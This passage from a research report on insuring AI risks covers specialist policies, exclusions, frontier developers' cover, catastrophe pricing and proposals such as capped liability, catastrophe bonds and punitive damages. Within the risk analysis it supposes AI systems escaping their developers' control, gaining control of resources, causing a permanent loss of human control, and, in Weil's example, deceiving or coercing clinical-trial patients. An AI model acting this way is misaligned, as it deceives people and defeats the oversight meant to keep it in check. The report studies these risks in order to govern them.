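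Ordinary software already causes correlated losses. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk, estimated the insured loss at between $400 million and $1.5 billion, which the market could absorb. CSIS cites the outage as a precedent for AI, although it argues that cyber losses mostly stay within individual organisations. AI therefore seems to differ from other software only in degree. It could be worse partly because people notice a crashed computer immediately, whereas a model's slightly wrong medical or financial advice might go unnoticed for months.

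CSIS considers information asymmetry the most fundamental problem and thinks the others would be easier to solve if insurers could verify how customers use AI. Verification would help an insurer set prices and avoid covering too many customers who rely on the same model. It would help much less with the capital needed to cover a failure that affects all those customers at once.

### Specialist policies

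While many insurers seek exclusions, a few sell policies that cover AI explicitly. The table gives some of the best-known ones.

| Seller | What the policy covers | Limit or main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Losses when a model performs below an agreed standard | Pays only for failures that the agreed measure captures |
| Armilla | Poor performance, invented answers, inaccuracies and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million per customer |
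| AIUC | Failures of AI agents | Up to $50 million per customer |
| AXA XL | Corrupted training data, use of data without permission and breaches of the EU's AI Act | Covers firms' own generative AI projects, not their use of services such as ChatGPT |
| PICC, a Chinese state-controlled insurer | Claims that AI-generated content infringed copyright, portrait rights or reputation | Covers only negligence or error |

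Munich Re has sold its policy since 2018. Its specialists first test the customer's model, then agree with the customer on a standard it must meet. For example, a lender might insure a tool that misses no more than 3% of forged documents. If the tool starts to miss 6%, Munich Re compensates the lender for its financial loss without anyone having to sue first. This avoids several of the problems in the Geneva Association's rating, because the insurer has examined the model, can measure a failure and knows the most it will have to pay.

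Other insurers have added AI cover to existing products. CFC wrote it explicitly into seven of its product lines in June 2026. Beazley's underwriters ask customers how they manage AI before offering cover. Testudo launched a policy in January 2026 for companies that face lawsuits over their use of generative AI.

These products show that insurers can cover everyday AI losses when they can measure the risk and limit the payout. They are less useful to a small firm that relies on another company's model, since neither the firm nor its insurer can inspect the model. The market is also small. Jia and colleagues cite a Deloitte forecast that AI insurance could be worth $4.7 billion a year worldwide by 2032, less than a tenth of what American firms already pay for commercial property insurance. Many in the industry compare the specialist policies with early cyber insurance, which also had narrow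 terms and low limits.

### China's state-led expansion

China's government is trying to increase AI cover. In March 2026 four government bodies, including the science ministry and the financial regulator, issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology. The guidelines make AI a priority and call for specialised products and reserves to support them. The first pilot zones are the Beijing region, the Yangtze River Delta and the Greater Bay Area, which includes Hong Kong and Shenzhen. CSIS contrasts this with the United States, where regulators have mostly approved insurers' requests to exclude AI from policies.

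Chinese premiums for technology insurance reportedly grew by about 44% in 2025, compared with 7.4% for the whole insurance industry. But that growth came before the guidelines, and the premiums cover many technologies besides AI. Demand may also explain some of the growth, since buyers in China and the United States showed the most interest in AI cover in the Geneva Association's survey.

A government that controls a large insurer can expand cover faster, because it can accept low profits in return for wider use of AI. It also bears part of any loss as the insurer's owner. PICC's AI policy covers disputes over content, which cause everyday losses. The Chinese expansion is therefore evidence that a state can create a market for ordinary AI risks, but not that the market could pay for a catastrophe.

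### What frontier developers can insure

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, face claims much larger than the specialist policies could pay. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon. Anthropic's copyright settlement alone was five times as large. Kalinich said at the time that insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover AI model providers.

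Both developers have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and uses to insure itself. A captive can set money aside for claims and buy reinsurance, but without reinsurance its payouts still come from the developer's own money.

Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other providers have similar terms. A firm that pays $60,000 a year for a model and loses $2 million because of the model's errors could recover at most $60,000 under that cap. If the firm's own insurer had excluded AI, the firm would bear the other $1.94 million. The main exception is for intellectual property claims, which the large providers promise to protect customers against.

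These contracts bind only the parties to them, so a third party injured by an AI system could still sue the developer for the full amount. A catastrophe would produce many such claims, and the developer could not pay for losses beyond its assets and insurance.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before a planned sale of shares to the public. In it, the company said its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the harm that AI incidents could cause, according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). It also warned that the losses could be beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026). Those two obstacles correspond to this report's capacity and pricing limits.

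The filing is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, because companies routinely list remote dangers so that shareholders cannot later accuse them of hiding any. It is better evidence of how little insurance Anthropic has, since the company knows its own policies and had no obvious reason to understate its coverage to investors. Anthropic also disclosed that insurance had not fully paid for its copyright settlement, so its insurers did not cover all of even a large ordinary loss (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

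Insurers could still face enormous claims from an AI catastrophe after excluding AI from liability policies, because life insurance usually pays whatever the cause of death. Suppose someone used AI to create a pathogen that killed a million Americans, half of whom had $150,000 each of life insurance. Life insurers would owe $75 billion, more than the insured losses of 11 September 2001 in recent prices. Families would receive this money whether or not the AI's developer could pay anything, but it would cover only a small part of the harm.

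Anthropic also told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). More insurance capacity could help the survivors of a catastrophe but would make no difference after human extinction.

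## Is an AI catastrophe uninsurable in principle?

Most disasters that people call AI catastrophes, such as an attack on power grids or an engineered pandemic, fall between the losses insurers already cover and human extinction in severity. Whether they are uninsurable in principle or only under present conditions depends on which of the three limits they reach.

### Pricing without a loss record

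The case that nobody can price an AI catastrophe is that none has happened, so insurers have no claims from which to estimate how often one would occur or what it would cost. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports that insurers hesitate over large AI losses because they lack reliable data and fear the costs could be extremely high.

AI also changes while insurers gather data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold during a one-year policy, so an insurer's records always come from weaker systems than the ones it covers. Insurers usually start with a little cover for a new risk and expand it as claims come in, but with AI this approach could leave them permanently behind the technology.

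Records of small losses may even mislead insurers. Trout and colleagues estimate that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. They caution that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. They also found that the worst incidents were becoming more serious. An insurer that looked only at claim frequency might conclude that AI was getting safer while the chance of a huge loss was rising.

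However, insurers have covered many risks without good records, as Knight saw at Lloyd's and Ericson and Doyle found in catastrophe insurance. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, looked at cyber attacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. Trout concluded that insurers price a danger fairly well once they recognise it, even with little data. Their ruinous mistakes come from dangers they never considered, such as a terrorist attack on the scale of September 11.

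Developers now describe AI catastrophes in public documents, so insurers can hardly overlook the possibility. Insurers also need some idea of how a catastrophe would happen. They could adapt models of earlier epidemics to an AI-assisted release of a known pathogen, but nobody has a comparable model of an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

Trout and colleagues also point out that nuclear insurers' prices were remarkably accurate by the 1970s, despite very limited data. This is good evidence that insurers can price the kinds of accidents that have happened. But no American reactor accident has ever exceeded the private layer of cover, so it is little evidence that they can price the largest ones.

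### The cyber insurance precedent

Legal scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026) give the most confident reply to the sceptics in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*. They predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing policies already cover much of this liability without mentioning AI, and insurers sell small amounts of explicit AI cover. Cyber insurance began in the same way and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Abraham and Sharkey also recommend analysing AI liability in separate categories, so that a problem with one type of claim does not make every type look uninsurable.

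The first notable cyber policies appeared in the late 1990s, with narrow terms and low limits. Insurers then excluded digital losses from ordinary policies, and a specialist market developed to cover them. Large data breaches at companies such as Target and Equifax between 2013 and 2017 gave underwriters years of losses to study. CSIS estimates that this process took about twenty years and doubts that there is that much time to develop AI insurance.

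Cyber insurers have also survived some large attacks. Trout notes that the NotPetya attack of 2017 caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims that year. That low figure is weaker evidence of good pricing than it seems, because some of the largest NotPetya claims, including a $1.4 billion claim by the drug company Merck, were made on property policies, whose insurers had not charged for cyber attacks.

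The precedent is strong evidence that insurers will learn to cover ordinary AI losses, which are also the main concern of Abraham and Sharkey's argument. The precedent doesn't extend easily to a catastrophe. A $1 trillion loss would equal about sixty years of American cyber premiums at the current level. Nuclear liability was once new too, and after almost seventy years private insurers still cover only $500 million per site.

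Insurers would also learn much less from twenty years of experience about a rare disaster than about data breaches. If the annual chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the chance of twenty years without one is 98%, and if the annual chance is 1 in 100, it is still 82%. Two decades without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence for either estimate over the other. Near misses and safety tests could provide evidence sooner, but only if experts agreed on how a near miss becomes a catastrophe.

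### Choosing a premium when models disagree

Insurers can set a price even when experts disagree. In *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, the philosopher Bradley (2024) offers a method for making insurance decisions about natural disasters, where disagreement is common. One assessment of hurricane risk in Florida drew on 972 models, while the standard record of hurricanes hitting the American Atlantic coast contains only about 300 storms.

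In Bradley's method, the insurer first decides how confident it needs to be that it will make a profit and avoid ruin. It should demand more confidence when more is at stake. It then takes the smallest set of models that provides that confidence, calculates a price from each and charges at least the highest. A common pricing formula, which Bradley uses, is

price = expected loss + (load × standard deviation)

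where the load is a number that reflects the cost of capital and how far the new policy's losses would coincide with the insurer's other losses.

Suppose a developer wants $100 million of cover against a severe AI accident that would use up the whole amount. Three models give different probabilities of the accident, and the insurer uses a load of 0.1.

| Yearly chance of the accident | Expected loss | Standard deviation | Price |
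|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $10,000 | $1 million | $110,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100,000 | $3.2 million | $416,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $1 million | $9.9 million | $2 million |

An insurer confident enough to rely on only the two more optimistic models would charge $416,000. A more cautious one would include the third model and charge $2 million, or 2% of the cover. That is expensive, but O'Hare airport paid 4.6% for its terrorism insurance after the 2001 attacks. So a hundredfold disagreement about the probability need not prevent a sale.

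If the evidence is very thin, the method may require an insurer to include almost every model anyone has proposed, and Bradley acknowledges that very wide sets lead to prices and capital requirements that are not commercially viable. This weakness matters for AI because experts on AI catastrophes disagree about what to model, whereas hurricane modellers share the same storm records and much of the same physics. Bradley suggests that insurers may be unable to cover the rarest and most dangerous events unless the public sector takes some of the exposure.

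The pricing limit depends on current knowledge and on how much cover the buyer wants. An insurer that can afford to lose $100 million can guess the probability, charge for the risk of being wrong and try again the next year, but it can't do this when the loss would bankrupt it.

### A trillion-dollar loss

Suppose an AI catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected loss is only $1 billion a year. But to pay in full, an insurer would need $1 trillion available, and investors who wanted the 10% return assumed earlier would charge about $100 billion a year to provide it. The table shows the total yearly price of full cover for this loss and two smaller ones, with the probability ten times lower and ten times higher. It also compares each loss with the roughly $1.1 trillion of capital that Trout reports for American property and liability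 insurers, using 2023 data.

| Loss | Price at 1 in 10,000 | Price at 1 in 1,000 | Price at 1 in 100 | Loss as a share of insurers' capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.2 billion | 2% |
| $100 billion | $10.0 billion | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion | 9% |
| $1 trillion | $100.1 billion | $100.9 billion | $109 billion | 91% |

For the largest loss, a hundredfold rise in the probability raises the price by only about 9%, so full cover would cost more than $100 billion a year even if experts agreed on the probability. Fortune reported from a securities filing that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, its annual revenue would be $68 billion. Full cover would cost about one and a half times that, and the company would still have to pay for computers and staff.

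Trout estimates that American property and liability policies provide $30 trillion to $45 trillion of cover in total, about 27 to 41 times the capital behind them. Another trillion dollars of cover would therefore add little to that total, but it would greatly increase the amount insurers might have to pay at once.

#### Cheaper capital

The table probably overstates the price, because the same capital could also back unrelated risks. Investors might then want only 1% for adding AI, in which case the trillion-dollar cover would cost about $11 billion a year, about a sixth of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate.

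But AI is a poor candidate for this kind of sharing. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) maps 55 types of AI threat against 26 insurance products and exclusions, and identifies dependence on a few underlying models as the clearest new limit on cover. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for more than 80% of deployments. AI companies have produced about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500 since late 2022, so a disaster that destroyed confidence in AI would lower the value of insurers' investments just as claims arrived.

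Catastrophe bonds would spread the loss among more investors, but those investors must set aside the full payout in advance, and these bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

An insurer could also lower the price by holding less capital. Insurers usually hold enough to keep their yearly chance of ruin below some threshold, which is 0.2% in one of Bradley's examples, but this rule doesn't limit how much they leave unpaid if they fail. Because the catastrophe has only a 0.1% yearly chance, an insurer with no other large risks could sell the trillion-dollar policy for little more than $1 billion a year, satisfy its own rule and default if the catastrophe happened.

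#### How much private insurers could cover

Trout estimates that no company can buy more than $20 billion of cover from commercial insurers across all its policies. Trout and colleagues expect private markets to provide limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and virtually none for larger ones.

These figures describe what insurers will commit to a single company or cause, which is much less than they could pay. Verisk's *Global Insured Catastrophe Losses Now Expected to Average $171 Billion Annually* (2026) estimates the world's average annual insured losses from natural disasters. A single $50 billion loss from AI would be less than a third of that annual average. Insurers can pay for natural disasters because they collect premiums from millions of exposed properties and understand the hazards fairly well. If they understood AI as well and could spread its losses as widely,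 the $50 billion boundary would probably rise.

Developers might not buy even $20 billion of cover. At the table's price of $2 billion a year, a developer could afford it but would pay about a hundred times the expected loss. If investors charged for only a tenth of the capital, the price would fall to about $220 million. Many companies would still prefer to go uninsured, particularly if a larger accident would bankrupt them anyway.

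Supporters of AI insurance mostly accept these limits. Trout and colleagues believe that large businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030, but their optimism about the ordinary market depends partly on leaving out one kind of catastrophe. They advise insurers to exclude losses that begin with a failure at the company supplying the underlying model, because insurers cannot yet bear so many losses at once.

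A government could cover far more than private insurers. The United States approved more than $5.7 trillion of pandemic relief within a year, so the state could cover a $1 trillion loss even though private insurers could not. But governments have limits too. Trout and colleagues put total American losses from the pandemic at roughly $20 trillion in 2026 prices, most of which nobody reimbursed.

### Extinction

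An insurance contract could not pay out after human extinction, because there would be no claimant, no insurer, no court to enforce the policy and no unaffected people whose premiums or taxes could pay for the loss. In the Bloomberg column *AI Insurance Is Expensive*, Levine (2025) observed that asking who would pay if AI wiped out humanity is perhaps not a well-formed question, since there would be nobody left to sue.

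Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls extinction an extreme version of the judgment-proof problem. When a company cannot pay for an ordinary disaster, a government can, but after extinction governments could not pay either.

An ordinary premium would not make a developer more careful about extinction, because an insurer charges for the claims it expects to pay. Suppose a policy pays up to $20 billion, and the yearly chance of a disaster that size is 1 in 1,000. The expected yearly payout is $20 million. An additional 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction adds nothing to that figure, because the insurer would never pay that claim. The chance of extinction could rise tenfold without giving the insurer any financial reason to raise the premium.

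Trout proposes that a government charge developers a fee in advance that reflects the chance of extinction. The fee might make developers more careful, but it would not insure anyone against extinction, and Trout recognises that it would work as a tax.

The owners and staff of an AI company would die too, which gives them a strong reason to be careful. But that reason covers only their own lives and those of people they care about. Someone who accepted a 1-in-1,000 risk of death to build a powerful AI system would impose the same risk on about eight billion others, an expected loss of eight million lives. Some may accept a large personal risk if they think a rival's success would be worse. Trout argues that leaders of AI companies appear to believe the race between them could decide humanity's fate.

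Trout and colleagues suggest that insurance might still reduce the chance of extinction indirectly, by covering smaller disasters with related causes. For example, an insurer that could lose $20 billion if a developer's model helped terrorists make a pathogen would want strict controls on the model, and those controls might also prevent a much worse attack. As with nuclear insurers' inspections, this works only where the same precautions prevent both the smaller and the larger disaster. A safeguard against misuse by terrorists might do little to stop an AI system from pursuing goals of its own.

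### Mass death short of extinction

A catastrophe that killed millions would leave claimants, and money would help them, as life insurance helps bereaved families now. Mass death therefore doesn't fully meet the compensation limit.

An AI catastrophe would reach the limit of insurers' capacity much sooner if liability were meant to reflect the full harm. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the health losses from COVID-19 in the United States, where more than a million people died, came to over $10 trillion, about nine times the capital of American property and liability insurers. The figure is a money value assigned to lives and illness, and families received only a small fraction of it. Even if a court found an AI developer liable for a disaster of that size, most of the judgment would go unpaid.

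Compensation also depends on people who have escaped the disaster. After an earthquake, an insurer's payment brings in builders and materials from elsewhere. If a pandemic killed a large part of the world's population, survivors might hold valid policies and still find no doctors to treat them or engineers to run the power stations. At some point well short of extinction, though nobody can say exactly where, more money would mainly raise the price of the remaining help.

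A permanent loss of human control over AI could have the same result with far fewer deaths. Survivors would have legal claims but might have no court able to enforce them. The compensation limit therefore depends on both how many people survive and whether institutions do.

### What insurers' refusal proves

Insurers have several reasons to refuse AI risks that do not depend on how dangerous AI is. The exclusions of 2026 are therefore weak evidence that the danger has escaped control, though people who fear AI could use Ulrich Beck's reasoning to argue that it has.

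Whether a risk can be insured depends partly on liability law. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that liability rules affect the cost of insurance, and that strict liability, under which a company pays without proof of fault, could harm the people it is meant to protect. Suppose an AI medical tool injures 1,000 patients a year, at a cost of $100,000 each. If patients must prove negligence and only a tenth succeed, the tool's insurer would expect to pay $10 million a year. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $100 million. An insurer might accept the risk under the first rule and refuse it under the second, even though the tool is equally dangerous.

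Current exclusions also follow lawsuits over matters such as copyright and defamation, and those lawsuits are weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. Insurers would have good reason to avoid a correlated loss even if it were very unlikely.

Some refusals to insure provide little evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. In the trillion-dollar example, suppose someone thinks the yearly chance of the catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. Full cover would cost at least $100 billion a year in both cases, so no developer could buy it and no insurer would offer it. Learning that insurers had refused would give this person no reason to favour either estimate.

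Willingness to insure is also poor evidence of safety. Before 2001, insurers covered terrorism for little or no extra charge because they had not thought about large attacks. A company that sells $50 million of AI cover has shown that it can afford to lose that much. Life insurers have no financial reason to include the risk of extinction in their premiums, so low premiums do not show that extinction is unlikely.

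An insurance market can also grow without making its customers much safer. A 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, described by CSIS, found that cyber insurers competed more on price and breadth of cover than on security standards. Insurers may even have helped finance criminals by reimbursing ransoms.

If several insurers inspected two developers and then charged the first half as much as the second for the same cover, that would be some evidence that the first developer's systems were safer. A lower price for a developer that adopted a particular safeguard would also be some evidence that its systems were safer. In both cases, the evidence would mainly concern losses within the policy's limit.

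### Where the boundary lies

An AI catastrophe can be uninsurable for now, without government support, or in principle, depending on its size and kind. The dollar figures in the table are rough because they are based on what insurers have been willing to do in other markets.

| Kind of loss | Main obstacle | Whether insurance is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about $20 billion | Pricing | Possible in principle, but current AI policies pay far less |
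| $20 billion to $50 billion | Pricing and capacity | Partly, if many insurers share the loss |
| $50 billion to several trillion dollars | Capacity | Mostly with government money |
| Millions of deaths, with institutions intact | Capacity and compensation | Survivors can receive support, but nothing makes good the deaths |
| Collapse of institutions, permanent loss of control, or extinction | Compensation | Impossible |

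The last group would remain uninsurable whatever researchers learned about prices or capital, even if they found that extinction was much less likely than people feared.

The boundaries between the other groups could move considerably. Insurers could pool more of the risk if evidence showed that AI failures seldom spread from one customer to another, or that providers can stop them within minutes. Safety tests that reliably predicted serious accidents would narrow the range of models an insurer had to consider. If investors found that AI losses were mostly unrelated to their other holdings, they would supply capital more cheaply. Evidence that one fault could disable hospitals, banks and power companies together would make less of the risk insurable.

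Legislators can also move the limit of insurability without changing the danger. In the earlier paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout argued that premiums for AI developers would be prohibitive without a liability cap. If a law capped a developer's liability at $20 billion, private insurers might be able to cover the full $20 billion. After a $1 trillion catastrophe, the other $980 billion would fall on the victims or the public.

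## Proposals for who should pay for an AI catastrophe

Some proposals aim to raise enough money to compensate the victims of an AI catastrophe. Others aim to make developers take more care by charging them for the danger beforehand. Compensation helps only if victims survive to receive it, but a charge collected in advance could make developers more careful even about extinction.

### Capped liability and compulsory insurance

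In 2024 Trout proposed adapting the American nuclear scheme to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Legislators would define these events, for example by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure or the involvement of biological weapons. The developer's liability would be strict and exclusive, so victims could sue the developer but not the hospital or power company using the model. The law would cap this liability and require the developer to insure against it.

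Exclusive liability eases the capacity limit. Without it, one accident could lead to claims against the developer, its cloud provider and thousands of customers, and an insurer that covered several of them would pay several times. Nuclear insurers removed this overlap in 1957, which helped them commit more money to each reactor. Compulsory insurance would make a developer pay premiums for the risk every year, before any accident. Trout thinks this matters because the most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the risk.

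Trout does not name a cap but argues that one far above $200 billion would make companies reduce their activity rather than take more care. The proposal's main weakness is that insurers could not cover anything close to $200 billion. Under a cap of that size, a developer with $20 billion of cover, the most Trout thinks any company can buy, could owe another $180 billion from its own assets. Many developers could not pay all of it. A lower cap would avoid this only by leaving more of the loss to the victims or the public.

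Geistfeld objects to broad strict liability because it makes people pay twice for the same protection. A patient's health insurance may already cover treatment for an injury. If the company that caused the injury must also insure against that bill, it will pass on the premium in its prices. This is a good reason not to apply strict liability to every AI error, but it matters less for a rule limited to catastrophes, because such a rule would add little to everyday prices.

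The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has also called for developers to carry liability insurance like that of nuclear operators.

### Layers of private and public money

In their July 2026 industry report, Trout and colleagues suggested that ordinary insurers pay first, followed by the AI industry through a mutual owned by frontier developers. The government would cover the rest. CSIS recommended a similar structure in September.

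CSIS attributes to the industry report figures of about $500 million for private cover and the low tens of billions for an industry fund that would pay next. But Trout and colleagues give $500 million and about $13 billion as the first two layers of the nuclear scheme, and they call the proportions of their AI version illustrative. The table assumes that five developers contribute equally to a $20 billion industry fund after an accident.

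| Damage | Insurers pay | Industry pays | Share per developer | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $500 million | $4.5 billion | $900 million | Nothing |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $20 billion | $4 billion | $29.5 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 million | $20 billion | $4 billion | $979.5 billion |

For a trillion-dollar loss, the scheme would rely almost entirely on the government's promise to pay. Developers would pay no more than they would for a $50 billion loss, so the scheme would give them no extra reason to prevent the larger one. The promise would also go further than the nuclear precedent. Both reports say the federal government backs reactor owners, but for large reactors Congress has committed no money above the cap.

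CSIS proposes that Congress prepare the backstop now and set its terms once a national database of AI incidents has provided better loss data. It argues that the backstop would cost nothing if private insurers manage on their own, because it would never pay out. But the government would still carry the risk of having to pay. If a $1 trillion loss has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, a promise to pay $979.5 billion of it has an expected cost of about $980 million a year, even if the loss never happens.

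Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could ask for security measures, disclosure or premiums in return. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model would help someone make a weapon, which no private evaluator could produce.

#### What would count as an AI accident

The nuclear scheme is hard to copy for AI. A reactor accident happens at a known site with a known owner, and instruments can detect the radiation, but an AI catastrophe may have none of these features. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that if an attacker uses AI to find a software flaw and write malware, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved.

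Suppose criminals use one company's model to find a software flaw, use another company's freely downloadable model to write malware that exploits it, and cause $30 billion of damage. A law that makes "the developer" pay would not settle which company owes the money. The developer of the downloadable model may also be in another country and have no record of who used it.

CSIS wants the law to define in advance the type of model failure, the minimum loss and the official who decides whether an event qualifies. It cites the dispute between Merck and its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to the company's claim for the NotPetya attack. They settled only in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

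The objection is weaker if a model escapes from its developer's own computers and damages other systems, because there would be one owner and probably a record of what happened, much as at a reactor. There are also fewer frontier developers than reactors, so collecting money from them would be simple. An industry fund could pay whenever AI had clearly contributed to the damage, without anyone deciding whose model was to blame. But then careful developers would help pay for damage caused by careless ones, and the fund would do less to encourage safety.

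*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article, proposes extending nuclear-style insurance to AI in fields such as health care and transport. The comparison with nuclear reactors is weakest in these fields because harm would come from many separate users. Private insurers are also more likely to learn to cover such losses themselves.

### Making developers pay for one another

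*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposed that when one frontier developer causes more damage than it can pay for, the others should pay the rest. Insurance guaranty funds in American states work this way, with insurers covering the claims of a failed competitor. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from measures such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

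Suppose a developer causes $300 billion of damage and can pay only $100 billion. Four other developers would have to cover the remaining $200 billion in proportion to their riskiness. If they accounted for 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the four's combined riskiness, they would owe $80 billion, $60 billion, $40 billion and $20 billion. Developers would therefore have a large financial interest in preventing one another's accidents. Friedman expects them to respond by sharing safety tools, agreeing to outside audits and forming mutuals to insure themselves.

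Dividing the cost among AI companies would ease the capacity limit only as far as the industry's wealth allowed, and a catastrophe would reduce that wealth. Investors might sell their stock in every AI company just as the companies had to pay. The suggested formula for each company's share is also a poor measure of safety. It uses computing power, model size and revenue, which reflect how much a developer does rather than how carefully it does it, so a company that doubled its safety staff would still owe the same share.

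The scheme could also create moral hazard, since a developer might take more risks if its competitors had to pay for part of the damage. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the responsible developer use up its own money first. But if that bankrupted it, a less careful company might acquire its technology and staff. Friedman therefore also considers a fixed dollar threshold, with the other developers' payments treated as loans. In every version, victims get nothing from the scheme unless they first establish in court that one developer is liable.

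### Catastrophe bonds for AI

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers could also get cover from investors through catastrophe bonds, which would pay out after a defined AI disaster. It assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that amount on top, so a developer would pay 10% to 14% of the cover annually. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could together buy about $350 million to $500 million of cover.

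According to the commentary, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, helped by regulations that made the bonds compulsory. Even $5 billion would be only 0.5% of a trillion-dollar loss.

Each developer's rate would also depend on a Catastrophic Risk Index, a score from independent safety assessments. The effect on developers would be small at first. On $100 million of cover, a safety improvement that lowered the rate by two percentage points would save $2 million a year, which might be less than the improvement cost.

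The bonds need a clear trigger. Paying only after a court awards damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above a set amount, would allow faster payment but might occur without a real disaster. AI Frontiers suggests setting the money aside when such an event occurs and releasing it after a court confirms liability. This would protect investors from false alarms, but victims would still have to wait for the court. The World Bank's pandemic bonds had a similar problem.

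AI shares would probably fall after a disaster that triggered the bonds, so investors would lose money on both. The commentary notes that they could offset this by betting against technology shares, but would probably want a higher rate on the bonds to cover the cost of the bet. It also argues that if the bonds did not sell, the danger might be greater than developers had assumed. A failed sale would be weak evidence of this, because investors might simply distrust the trigger or the safety scores.

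### Charging for disasters nobody could repay

#### A fee for each training run

Trout's proposed advance fee for extinction and other uninsurable dangers would be part of a compulsory government indemnity. A developer would owe the fee each time it trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power. A government agency would put a value on each kind of disaster, and experts would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey. If they estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a training run would lead to a $1 trillion disaster, the fee for that danger would be $100 million. A 1 in 1,000 chance would raise it to $1 billion.

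Experts might answer carelessly, and developers would have a reason to understate the danger. Trout would therefore reward respondents through a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. Answers that prove more common than the group predicted earn a bonus. Suppose the experts predict that 20% of them will put the risk above 1 in 1,000, and 35% do. Those who gave that answer earn a bonus. The other 65% lose points because the group had predicted they would make up 80%.

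This encourages honesty because people who hold an opinion usually think it is more common than other people think it is. Each expert should therefore expect their own honest answer to be more common than the group predicts. To deal with developers' conflict of interest, Trout suggests excluding a developer's own answers when calculating its fee and making sure most respondents are independent.

The government would use some of the money to support safety research that developers also chose to fund, adding more to projects with many contributors. Under the standard formula, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would get another $12 million from the government, while one that received $4 million from a single developer would get nothing more.

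The scoring method rewards experts for honesty, but the fee will still be wrong if most of them share a mistaken belief. Trout criticises the old nuclear indemnity fees because they depended on a reactor's power rather than on how safely its owner ran it. A fee based on computing power has much the same flaw, since two developers that used the same amount would pay similar fees even if one was far more careful.

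#### Weil's punitive damages

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe when their AI systems cause smaller accidents. Courts would do this through punitive damages, which are payments on top of a victim's actual loss. They would award these damages when the developer could have prevented the injury by the same precautions that make a catastrophe less likely.

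In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for the punitive damages S that one victim would receive:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. CP is the victim's own loss, and CT is the total compensable harm that the system was expected to cause. EP measures how closely the victim's injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halved the expected injury would also have halved the risk, and 0.2 if they would have reduced the risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure across all the compensable harm.

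Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces patients into taking part. Suppose that training and deploying it created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, N is $80 billion. Suppose also that CT is $400 million and EA is 0.1. The table compares a patient the system deceived with a clinic that lost the same amount through its billing errors.

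| | Deceived patient | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Actual loss (CP) | $2 million | $2 million |
| Share of compensable harm (CP / CT) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Connection to the catastrophic risk (EP) | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Connection relative to the average (EP / EA) | 2 | 0.1 |
| Punitive damages (S) | $800 million | $40 million |

If the actual injuries matched the expected ones, the victims together would receive $80 billion in punitive damages. The developer could not reduce that total by preventing ordinary injuries alone, because the remaining victims would receive larger shares. But halving the chance of extinction would save it $40 billion.

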